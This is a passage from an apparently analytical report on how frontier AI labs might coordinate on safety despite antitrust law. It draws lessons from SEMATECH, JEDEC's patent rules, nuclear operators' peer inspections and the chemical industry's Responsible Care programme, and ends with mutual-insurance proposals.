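Their reasons differed. One respondent thought the labs had already shown that they lack the incentive to keep the public safe, and wanted the government to regulate them in advance. Another pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A third worried that if courts let safety excuse a loss of competition, companies would ask them to weigh many other social goals too, a step that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. Only one respondent was open to an exemption, but feared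 a slippery slope without clear rules for explicit coordination.

Felstead largely agrees with them. He doesn't want to exempt AI companies from antitrust law, and thinks policymakers already have most of the tools they need. The more relaxed respondents expect courts to separate good agreements from bad ones by applying the rule of reason. Felstead is more concerned about delay and fear, because a company's lawyers may advise against a useful agreement long before any judge considers it. The lawsuit supports him, since subscribers sued within a week of statements that committed nobody to anything.

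### What the labs can already do

Antitrust law is a minor obstacle to most of the ways labs have tried to reassure one another. Anthropic admitted METR's staff and OpenAI published its loss figures without needing a competitor's consent. Labs can also share jailbreaks and warnings about attackers, as the members of the Frontier Model Forum have done since 2025, if they keep the exchange to security. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

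The antitrust risk grows as the information gets closer to a lab's commercial plans. OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025, and Felstead suggests they may have avoided unreleased ones for fear of regulators. Secrecy is at least as good an explanation, since neither lab would want to show its next product to its main competitor. But if they had shared unreleased models, a court might well have asked why two rivals were privately exchanging details of future products.

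Public disclosure is safer than private disclosure because customers and regulators can see it too. For example, if METR found that a lab had exceeded its own published limit, telling only the chief executives of competing labs could look like policing a cartel. Announcing the finding publicly would reach them just as fast and carry less legal risk.

Antitrust law therefore mainly prevents labs from turning trust into a mutual promise about speed, and does little to prevent them from learning whether they can trust one another. Labs could do without such a promise if each slowed down in steps that the others could see. This would be much harder if there were several competitors or if labs took a long time to detect what the others were doing, and a pact or a legal duty would then be more useful.

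Antitrust law is a weak excuse for not slowing down. It doesn't stop a lab from slowing down on its own, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say they slowed parts of their training in 2026 without an exemption. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February, its main argument was that competitors would race ahead, which would have been true even without the Sherman Act. Altman said in September that OpenAI could begin without waiting for an exemption, so it can hardly blame the lack of one for not fully admitting evaluators.

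Antitrust law gives the labs a better excuse for not agreeing on pace, though they could test it. One or more of them could send the Justice Department a short, specific plan and ask for a business review letter. The Department normally publishes these requests and its answers, which a lab seeking a private understanding with its rivals would dislike. A favourable reply would also weaken the excuse of any lab that wanted credit for a slowdown it never expected to carry out.

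## Chip-industry consortia: SEMATECH and the JEDEC memory standards

American chipmakers in the 1980s competed about as hard as AI labs do now, and they too worried that antitrust law forbade them to cooperate. After Congress relaxed the law for joint research in 1984, fourteen chipmakers founded a shared laboratory called SEMATECH. Chipmakers also agreed on common designs for memory chips through a standards body called JEDEC. In both organisations, companies had to trust competitors with valuable information, and some companies in each withheld it.

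### A foreign rival and public money

By the mid-1980s Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that Japanese factories got 98 percent of their wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) through production, compared with 80 to 90 percent at American factories. A Pentagon task force found Japan ahead in 12 of 25 chip products and processes, and the United States ahead in 5. The military did not want to depend on foreign chips for its weapons.

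SEMATECH opened in August 1987. Only American-owned companies could join. Its members, which included Intel, IBM, AT&T, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Micron, accounted for about three quarters of American chip sales. The Defense Department matched their dues with up to $100 million a year, which gave SEMATECH an annual budget of about $200 million. SEMATECH could not sell chips, and its members were free to do any research they liked on their own.

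According to Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), each SEMATECH member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2 percent, while one with sales of $3 billion paid half a percent. Many small firms said they could not afford to join.

The economists' model explains why SEMATECH needed compulsory dues. Suppose a dollar of joint research is worth as much to each member as 10 cents of its own research. If all fourteen members pay a dollar and the government matches them, SEMATECH has $28 to spend and each member gets research worth $2.80. But a member that keeps its dollar shrinks the budget by only $2, so it loses just 20 cents' worth of research. Each member would therefore rather let the others pay, which makes voluntary dues a prisoner's dilemma. Without the government's money,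 each member would still get $1.40 for its dollar if all paid. The subsidy raised that return but did not remove the temptation to let others pay.

Members also promised to support SEMATECH for its first four years and to give two years' notice before leaving. The notice period gave the others time to adjust if a company lost interest. AI labs could put a similar clause in an agreement on pacing, though it would not help if a lab secretly broke the agreement instead of leaving openly.

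Clark McFadden, a lawyer who introduced Moore's talk, doubted that SEMATECH would have formed without the government. He thought the government's participation had made most companies feel that they could not risk being left out. The government paid half of SEMATECH's costs and, if McFadden is right, also gave each company reason to expect that its competitors would join.

### What the members would not share

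SEMATECH first planned to run two production lines, using memory-chip technology from AT&T and IBM. According to GAO's *Federal Research* (1989), a review by Congress's auditors, AT&T gave SEMATECH its manufacturing process and sent people to help install it. But AT&T considered the process proprietary, so SEMATECH could not share the details with the other members. SEMATECH then hired Hewlett-Packard to develop a test chip for the next stage, on terms that let every member see the process data.

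According to Moore, members also disagreed about SEMATECH's purpose. Some expected to receive the next generation of chip technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. SEMATECH spent heavily on production lines at the start and made little progress.

In its second year, SEMATECH shifted from joint work on members' own processes to working with their equipment suppliers. The main reason, according to *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998), was that chipmakers were reluctant to share process technologies critical to their success in the market. But they bought equipment from much the same suppliers, and could help improve it without revealing how they used it. Spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half of that year's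 budget.

The change moved the problem of trust to the suppliers, who feared that their secrets would leak to competitors. SEMATECH responded by doing most equipment projects at the suppliers' sites and generally letting them keep the intellectual property. At first, members got a year's exclusive use of equipment that SEMATECH had helped develop. After complaints from suppliers and non-members, SEMATECH dropped this rule in 1991 but let members buy new equipment six to nine months before anyone else.

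LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that the consortium had strayed from developing processes for advanced chips and was giving cash to equipment companies. Its new focus was narrow enough for most members to share, but it was no longer the work these three had wanted to pay for.

### Staff on loan

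More than half of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff were employees of member companies, on loan for six months to two and a half years. They worked together in Austin, Texas, and then took what they learned back to their employers.

A company that feared losing its best engineers to SEMATECH might have sent its worst ones. The Los Angeles Times (1991) noted that companies were reluctant to commit their best people to such projects. To reassure them, SEMATECH promised not to hire anyone on loan permanently without the employer's consent. One senior engineer told GAO that his company screened seven applicants for each one it put forward. Companies also had their own reason to send good people, since a weak engineer would bring back less knowledge. When GAO interviewed executives of the member companies two years later, they singled out the staff loans as effective.

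Members also learned about one another through the loans and meetings. Moore said antitrust fears had previously kept companies from talking except at certain conferences. Once they could talk, they found they were all moving in roughly the same direction and working on the same problems, and they wasted less effort on dead ends.

AI labs might learn less from loans of this kind. Their researchers already change employers often, and Altman and Amodei worked together for years without coming to trust each other. But staff who move permanently must please a new employer, while staff on loan work for a common project and then return to their own labs. Labs could, for example, lend people to a joint project on detecting misbehaviour in AI agents without showing competitors how they train their models. The Frontier Model Forum's members exchange warnings, which requires much less of them than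 working side by side for two years.

### Did SEMATECH revive American chipmaking?

Irwin and Klenow measured SEMATECH's effect on its members' research spending, using accounts from 1970 to 1993 for 71 companies, six of them members. The sample omitted large members such as IBM because chips were not their main business. After SEMATECH opened, research spending rose from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales at the members, and from 7.4 to 11.3 percent at the other companies.

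New, research-heavy companies might have caused some of that difference, so the economists compared each company with its own past and adjusted for its age, its research spending the year before and industry-wide conditions. They estimated that SEMATECH reduced members' total research spending, including dues, by between 1.0 and 1.8 percent of sales. If 1.4 percent is typical, the six members, which had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, spent about $300 million a year less on research than they would have without SEMATECH.

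A fall in research spending is beneficial if members were getting the same knowledge with less duplication. Irwin and Klenow preferred this explanation and concluded that it gave the government no reason to subsidise SEMATECH, because companies already had enough reason to save money together. In their model, a saving of 1.4 percent of sales implies that a dollar of joint research was worth about 9 cents of each member's own research.

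Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. One estimate, published as a fall of 1.04 percentage points, came out at 0.01. Twelve of the 71 companies did not make or design chips. When Flamm and Wang kept only companies that made or designed integrated circuits, calculations that gave large companies more weight still showed a fall of 1.2 to 1.5 points, while those that weighted all companies equally showed a smaller fall or none. Adding five more years and dozens of companies made the estimates less precise.

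They also disputed the conclusion about subsidies. If joint research makes a company's own projects more profitable, a consortium can reduce duplicated research and still lead its members to start new projects. The effect on total spending is therefore not enough to determine which kind of research SEMATECH did or whether it deserved public money. Flamm and Wang cautiously agreed that members' spending probably fell somewhat, which seems to be the most the data can support.

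SEMATECH has been credited with saving the American chip industry. American companies overtook Japanese ones in world chip market share in 1992. In its final report to the Defense Department, SEMATECH (1997) called its strategy "a resounding success", though it gave most of the credit for the recovery in chips to its members' employees. It claimed more credit for itself in the equipment industry, on which it had spent about 60 percent of its money.

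Irwin and Klenow pointed out that SEMATECH began just as the dollar fell, a trade agreement limited Japanese competition, and demand moved from memory chips to microprocessors, which Intel made. These changes could explain most of the recovery. Moore, a strong supporter of SEMATECH, also thought many factors were responsible. The members' continued funding is better evidence that SEMATECH was useful. By the time federal funding ended in 1996, the government had spent $848 million and the members $863 million, and the members then increased their contributions.

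By then the Japanese threat had faded. SEMATECH invited foreign companies into a project in 1995, and by the early 2000s five of its thirteen members were foreign. The members kept cooperating without the common threat that had helped to bring them together.

### The cost of going first

SEMATECH's first international project was closer to an agreement on pace. In the mid-1990s chipmakers wanted to move from wafers 200 millimetres across to 300-millimetre ones, which would hold more chips. Developing the equipment would probably cost more than $10 billion, about ten times as much as the previous change in wafer size.

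In earlier changes of wafer size, one company had gone first. Intel led the move to 150 millimetres and IBM the move to 200, and each had to buy test wafers, subsidise suppliers and guarantee orders. Ham and colleagues report that people at both companies thought the costs had outweighed the benefits of getting the equipment early. Intel took two years longer than it expected to reach full production in its first 150-millimetre factory.

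This time no company wanted to lead. Thirteen companies from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan formed one consortium, and ten from Japan formed another. Together they made most of the world's chips. They agreed on standards before anyone built a factory, and cut the number of designs for the carriers that move wafers around a factory from ten to two. The agreement did not settle when each company would move, and suppliers later complained that they had invested in the new equipment before the chipmakers were willing to buy it.

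The chipmakers could wait for one another because going first lost money. A lab that releases a stronger model before its competitors usually gains customers and investors. If regulators or courts made the first company to release a dangerous model pay heavily for any harm, labs might have a similar reason to wait, at least with models whose dangers they did not yet understand.

### The patents behind the memory standards

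A computer maker wants to buy memory chips from several suppliers and have them all work in the same machine. JEDEC, the Joint Electron Device Engineering Council, brings chipmakers and their customers together to agree on standard designs that make this possible. Each participant takes the risk that another secretly owns a patent on part of the standard and could demand high royalties once the industry has built factories around it.

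To prevent this, JEDEC's guidelines required members to reveal patents and patent applications that would affect a standard, according to Troutman's *In the Matter of Rambus, Inc*. Before JEDEC approved the standard, members holding such patents also had to agree to license them on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

Rambus, which designs memory technology and licenses it to chipmakers, joined JEDEC in 1992. While its representatives attended meetings, the company was pursuing patents on features that JEDEC later included in its standards. One was sending data on both the rise and fall of a clock signal, which doubles the transfer rate. Rambus left in 1996, telling JEDEC that its licence terms might not be consistent with those of standards bodies. According to Quimbee's *Rambus Inc. v. FTC*, in 1999 it began asserting its patents against companies that used the standards.

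The FTC filed a complaint against Rambus in 2002, and the case depended partly on what JEDEC's rules had required. Smith and Marcinko report that an administrative judge dismissed the complaint in 2004 because the rules had not imposed a clear duty on Rambus to disclose its patents and applications. In a related case in 2003, a federal appeals court had criticized JEDEC's policy for "a staggering lack of defining details."

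In 2006 the FTC's five commissioners unanimously overruled the judge, finding that Rambus had deceived the other JEDEC members and used its position to "hold up" the memory industry. By the time Rambus demanded royalties, switching to another design would have been very expensive for companies. In 2007 the FTC ordered Rambus to license its technology at capped rates for three years and royalty-free after that, according to Hogan Lovells.

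An appeal court threw out the FTC's decision against Rambus in April 2008. The FTC had argued that if Rambus had been open, JEDEC would either have chosen a different design or have made Rambus promise reasonable royalties, but the FTC could not establish which. The court accepted that the first outcome might have shown an unlawful monopoly, but held that the second would not. Mondaq's *FTC's Rambus Decision Concerning Patent Holder's Behavior in Standard Setting Process* explains that charging more does not shut competitors out and may even attract them. Because the FTC could not rule out the second outcome, its case failed even if Rambus had deceived JEDEC's members.

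The judges also doubted that it had. Reuters (2008) quoted them as saying that the FTC had taken "an aggressive interpretation of rather weak evidence". The FTC asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but the Court declined in 2009. Later that year Rambus settled a similar European case by promising to charge no royalties for five years on the standards that JEDEC had adopted while Rambus was a member, and to limit its royalties on later ones.

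The courts never established that Rambus broke a rule, mainly because the rule was so unclear. Members had assumed they all understood their duties the same way, but Rambus adopted a narrow reading, from which it gained the most. AI labs have made promises at least as vague, such as OpenAI's promise to assist a "value-aligned" competitor.

### Duties with a penalty attached

After the ruling, Mondaq (2008) urged standards bodies to write clear patent rules and enforce them, since they could not rely on the FTC to do so. Some had already begun. JEDEC rewrote its policy to define more precisely what members must disclose, and it asks patent holders to state in writing whether they will license on reasonable terms.

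VITA, which sets standards for specialised computers, went further in 2006. Before the group settles on a design, members must disclose the relevant patents they know of and state the highest royalty they would charge. A member that fails to disclose a patent must license it free of charge. VITA first asked the Justice Department for a business review letter, and the Department said it did not intend to challenge the policy. In 2007 the IEEE, a much larger body, adopted a milder version in which stating a maximum royalty is optional.

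VITA's penalty removes the incentive to hide a patent. Suppose a patent would earn its owner $10 million a year if disclosed early, when the group could still choose another design, and $100 million a year if revealed after the industry was committed. Hiding it would still earn $50 million a year on average if a court would disallow the hidden patent half the time, but nothing if the rules made every hidden patent free to use.

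This works partly because a company can't collect royalties on a patent without revealing it. Other members may wait a long time to find out about the patent, as they did with Rambus, but they will find out once the company asks for royalties. But a lab that broke an agreement on pace could profit without ever revealing when it sped up, so labs would need evaluators to detect violations.

With evaluators in place, labs could copy the penalty. A lab that trained a model past an agreed limit might have to keep it off the market until its competitors had caught up. This rule would remove much of the gain from cheating without requiring the labs to put a price on the harm. But it would also be an agreement among competitors to withhold a product, so it would carry far more antitrust risk than VITA's policy.

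### Why a slowdown asks for more

SEMATECH and JEDEC helped their members make better products sooner. The plan SEMATECH adopted in 1992 aimed in part to shorten the time between generations of technology. By the early 2000s, according to Michael Polcari of IBM, a new generation was arriving every two years instead of three. McFadden thought SEMATECH had met its goals without weakening competition among its members. Joint safety research might likewise save AI labs money, which they would be free to spend on larger models.

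Fear of Japan gave American chipmakers a reason to cooperate, because it would help them catch up. American AI labs have a common rival in China, and that rivalry has already led three of them to share information about copying. But a strong foreign competitor makes it harder for the labs to agree to slow down.

Public money would probably matter less to AI labs too. The government's $100 million a year doubled SEMATECH's budget but would add very little to the billions that the labs raise from investors. Legal permission to cooperate, which the chipmakers also received, might help them more than a subsidy.

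The gain from compatibility makes a standard easier to keep than a slowdown. In the original stag hunt, the trust threshold was 0.67. Suppose two chipmakers each get 4 if both follow a standard, a company that uses its own design gets 2 whatever the other does, and a company that follows the standard alone gets 1. The threshold is then 1/(2 + 1), or 0.33. A chipmaker that abandons the standard gains nothing at its rival's expense and loses customers whose machines its chips no longer fit, whereas a lab that abandons a slowdown may win customers.

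Neither SEMATECH nor JEDEC asked its leading member to give up a lead. AT&T kept its process secret and remained a SEMATECH member in good standing, and companies that disliked the consortium's new direction could leave and continue their research alone. Rambus had the most distinctive technology and the most to lose from JEDEC's licensing terms, and it left. In a slowdown, the lab with the best model would have the strongest reason to leave, and the others could hardly continue the slowdown without it.

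## Industry self-policing after disasters: nuclear power and chemicals

American nuclear operators, and later chemical companies, cooperated because in each industry a disaster at one company had turned the public against all of them, whereas chipmakers had cooperated to catch up with Japan and make their products compatible. Both industries wrote common safety standards. The nuclear operators' Institute of Nuclear Power Operations became one of the most admired examples of self-regulation, but the chemical companies' programme, Responsible Care, did little or nothing to reduce its members' pollution in its first decade.

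### Why firms police one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but it frightened the public and brought stricter regulation for every operator. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), the operators soon realised that they were "hostages of each other". In *Hostages of Each Other*, his history of what followed, the political scientist Joseph Rees described their self-regulation as a surprising success.

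Shared blame leads firms to police one another, as an example with invented numbers shows. Ten companies each have a 2 percent chance of a serious accident every year, and each can halve that chance by spending 2 on safety. An accident costs the company responsible 100 and each of the other nine 50, through lost trust and new rules. Spending 2 reduces a company's own expected loss by only 1, so it won't do so on its own. But its spending would also save the other nine 0.5 each, or 4.5 in total. If all ten spend, each is 3.5 better off.

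These companies face a prisoner's dilemma, so trusting one another doesn't help. Shared blame gives each company a reason to make the others careful, but no extra reason to be careful itself. A penalty of more than 1 for carelessness would solve the problem, and the other nine companies would gain by imposing it on a careless one.

Shared blame can also lead companies to hide one another's mistakes. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging details about both companies began to come out. Trout reports that they settled abruptly under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted no more bad publicity.

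### Inspections by peers

The operators founded the Institute in 1979, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators visits each plant and watches its crews at work. The Institute then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but it reads them out at a meeting of the members' chief executives.

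The chief executives must attend that meeting and answer for any of their plants that perform poorly, according to Claims Journal (2010). Michael Morris, who chaired a utility with dozens of power plants, told the magazine that he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear units but was less sure about a pair of his coal-fired ones.

The Institute also monitors plants between visits. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place explained that operators can compare their reactors' data with the rest of the industry's. If the Institute finds a large enough gap in a plant's performance, it writes an "area for improvement".

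A poor rating can also raise a company's insurance premiums. The operators own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sells policies only to members of the Institute and uses the inspections to help set premiums. This adds some of the penalty missing from the example above.

Insurance alone had not led the operators to inspect one another. Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they had liability cover from a pool of ordinary insurance companies. In 1975, Congress had also required all of them to contribute if one plant had an accident too expensive for its own policy, which gave them a financial stake in one another's safety. They founded the Institute only after Three Mile Island.

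The Institute can also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that the Institute, in its first 15 years, persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular safety problems. Of everything the Institute did, this is the most relevant to AI labs, because companies stopped work at the urging of a body run by their peers.

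### Peach Bottom

The Institute's hardest known test came at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The *Peach Bottom chronology* by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, records that the Institute found "clear evidence of declining performance" there in December 1984 and called the problems longstanding. The next year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls.

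Private criticism did not change Philadelphia Electric enough. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the company's Peach Bottom plant to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, explained that NRC investigators had confirmed the information before the agency acted.

The Institute made its main intervention while the plant was closed. On 11 January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, wrote to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board, and the Institute asked for the letter to be made public. Pate called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed a major breakdown in management. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January with a note saying that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later,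 according to Three Mile Island Alert. Trout, citing Rees, credits the Institute with forcing out a chief operating officer and a chief executive by giving the NRC damaging information about their company.

By late January the shutdown had reportedly cost Philadelphia Electric $58 million, about 46 times the $1.25 million that the NRC fined the company in August. The fine was the largest ever for a utility, according to NRC (1988). The plant stayed closed until 1989.

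The Institute's criticism of Peach Bottom had much more effect once the NRC had closed the plant, although the case is often described as an example of peer pressure. The company's board needed the regulator's permission to reopen, so it could hardly ignore a public letter from the rest of the industry. The Institute also contributed, because it could judge the company's managers as fellow professionals and had years of inspections to support its view.

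### Did the Institute make plants safer?

American reactors became much more reliable. Their capacity factor, the electricity they produce as a share of what they could produce at full power all year, was below 60 percent in 1980. By 2009 it was 90.5 percent, according to slides by Rogers (2011), *Oil & Gas Operational Reliability & Safety*. Badly run plants break down more often and spend more time closed, so the capacity factor partly reflects how well companies run them. But it measures safety only indirectly, and a company could also raise it by postponing necessary maintenance.

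It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the Institute. The NRC tightened its own rules after the same accident, and operators gained experience. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners more reason to keep reactors running, and companies with good records bought plants from others. Every operator had joined the Institute, so researchers have no outsiders to compare with its members.

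The Institute's inspections were also fallible. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had built up over years when both the Institute and the NRC were inspecting the plant.

Even so, the Institute had some influence on particular companies, and Peach Bottom is better evidence of this than the national average. Trout concludes that the Institute substantially raised safety standards, but also stresses the NRC's power to revoke licences.

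### Responsible Care without outside checks

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the chemical industry in the United States fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

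The chemical industry's main trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results, so a company that had promised to reduce waste could start with office paper rather than chemical waste. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive.

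The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using federal records from 1987 to 1996 of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. The programme had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants.

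The economists weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a simple total in pounds would have counted food colouring the same as poison gas. They based each weight on the smallest spill of that chemical that companies must report, so a pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then estimated each plant's normal emissions for its size, branch of the industry and year, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that level. They used the yearly change in this gap to judge whether a company was improving relative to others.

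In the main comparisons, Responsible Care's members improved more slowly than other companies, and the difference was statistically significant. When King and Lenox compared each company or plant with its own past, members still seemed to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant. This second comparison provided little evidence about the programme's effect because it relied on companies that joined later or left, and most members had joined at the start.

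The results have other weaknesses. Emissions often fall suddenly when a company installs new equipment, and the models explained little of the year-to-year variation. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed improvement.

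The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. Members could truthfully advertise their progress, and few customers would have known that non-members had done at least as well. After 1990, improvement sped up among non-members but not among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, as expected of companies with a reputation to lose, but so were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business. Joining was a poor signal by the second test, because a heavily polluting company could join as easily as a cleaner one and had more criticism to escape.

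### What later studies found

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants over a longer period, from 1988 to 2001. They tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join, partly by using the characteristics of a company's other plants to predict membership. They estimated that belonging to Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to about four years of that decline.

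*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, found that the programme did reduce accidents. Its main estimate was that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent. When the economists instead matched each member's plant with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

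The results may differ because accidents make news and damage a company's own plant, while routine emissions mostly end up in a federal database. Companies that feared for the industry's reputation would have worked harder to prevent explosions than to cut routine emissions. If so, firms that share blame will be much better at policing failures the public can see than those it can't.

The association reformed Responsible Care in 2002, and the new version required outside auditors to certify every member. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, one reason for the reform was that laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the programme's activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits. An article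 from the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, says that King and Lenox's research helped bring about the reform.

The final version of a study by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found that outside certification had no discernible effect on emissions. The study compared members with non-members before and after outside certification began, using data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. A similar study of 1,460 facilities, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no significant effect on accidents.

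The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, not whether the goals were ambitious. A company could have excellent paperwork and still pollute as much as before. The studies therefore suggest that outside checks do little if they don't examine results and nobody punishes poor performers. They don't show that inspections like the nuclear operators' would have failed.

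### What separated the two industries

King and Lenox compared their findings with Rees's account of the nuclear industry. They pointed out that the Institute had fewer members, that regulation limited competition among them, and that the NRC was what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The Institute had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

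| | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies | AI labs in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Teams that include competitors' staff | At first each company itself, later outside auditors | Evaluators at some labs, and auditors that each company hires |
| What they check | How crews run the plant | At first management practices, later management systems | Models and safeguards, with access that varies by lab |
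| Who learns of a poor result | Every chief executive | Mainly the company and the association | Mainly the company, and the public in part |
| Penalty | Embarrassment, higher premiums, a report to the NRC | Expulsion, which the association never used | None under the White House Accord |
| Regulator in reserve | The NRC, which can close a plant | Environmental agencies, which enforce the law but not the codes | No federal agency with comparable powers |
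| Competition for customers | Little, because most utilities had regional monopolies | Direct | Direct |

Two industries are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, but the changes within each one offer some evidence. In both, inspection without a credible penalty was not enough. Chemical companies added outside checks but no serious penalties, and performance did not measurably improve. At Peach Bottom, the Institute inspected and criticised the plant for more than two years, but the company's leaders lost their positions only after the NRC had shut it down.

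The role of regional monopolies is less certain. For much of the Institute's early history, a utility that spent more on safety could usually ask its state regulator to let it raise prices, and it did not lose customers to another nuclear operator. It could also share a better maintenance method without helping a competitor. But the Institute survived after many states introduced competition, so monopolies may matter more for starting such a body than for keeping it going.

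Safe operation also became profitable in nuclear power, since a well-run reactor produces more electricity. A chemical company can usually make as much product with dirty emissions as with clean ones. AI labs fall between these two cases because their customers want reliable agents, but a lab earns nothing by slowing development to study a rare danger if its competitors keep going.

### Which conditions AI labs meet

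AI labs share a risk to their reputations. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warned that a single large AI disaster could undermine public trust and stall the whole technology, as accidents did in nuclear power. Amodei reasoned similarly when he asked every lab to treat the Hugging Face attack as its own. Frontier labs are also few enough for their leaders to know one another and meet in one room.

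But an accident at one lab may also help its competitors. In the earlier example, each company lost 50 when another had an accident. If it also won customers worth 60 from the company responsible, it would come out 10 ahead and have no reason to prevent the accident. Nuclear operators with regional monopolies could not expect such a gain. AI labs would probably welcome a small scandal at a rival but fear one so large that governments restricted them all, so they have the most reason to police one another to prevent the worst accidents.

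Peer inspection would also be harder among AI labs than among nuclear utilities. An engineer inspecting a rival lab might learn how to train a better model, which would matter more to competition than a better way to maintain a pump learned at another utility. Outside evaluators avoid this problem, but they don't normally present their findings to a lab's competitors with the responsible chief executive there to answer for them.

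Trout thinks labs also face a danger that would remain even if every leader were selfless. Suppose five labs independently judge whether a new system is safe, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases a dangerous system is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Labs could reduce the risk by comparing evidence before any of them acted, even if none could punish the others.

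The Frontier Model Forum might fill part of this role, but Trout thinks it is still very far from resembling the nuclear Institute. The Forum doesn't inspect its members, and a lab that leaves can still sell its models. The government has also shown that it can intervene. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that cyber fears had pushed officials into improvised regulation twice that summer, first over models from Anthropic and then over models from OpenAI. Labs have reason to fear improvised action, but they can't predict it the way a reactor operator can predict how the NRC will respond to a sleeping crew.

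### A mutual insurer for AI

Trout's proposal is the closest to the nuclear arrangement. Congress or another legislature would require the few leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes, including some that insurers usually exclude. They could not buy it from their own subsidiaries, which is what the largest technology companies would otherwise do. Trout hopes the labs would respond by forming a mutual insurer like the nuclear operators', with engineers on loan from its members. If they didn't, the government could make insurance companies form a pool to cover them at a higher price.

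A mutual insurer would give each lab a direct financial interest in the others' safety and provide staff to examine it. It could also refuse to insure a lab that ignored its advice, which would be a much stronger penalty than a high premium. Trout estimates that insurers might charge annual premiums of 6 to 10 percent of the cover on smaller policies. At that rate, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions.

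Trout doubts that money is the main influence on the people who run labs. He thinks Altman and Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. His case therefore depends mostly on the insurer's inspections, safety research and power to refuse cover. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund the paper.

Insurers would also struggle to price a disaster that has never happened. As Trout acknowledges, nobody can commercially insure against human extinction, so an insurer could influence that risk only by reducing smaller risks that have similar causes.

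In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) also prefers compulsory liability insurance to auditors that developers choose. An auditor who wants to be hired again has reason to be lenient, whereas an insurer has to pay for dangers it misses. This objection to auditors applies to those that companies have agreed to hire under the White House Accord.

### The brokers' model

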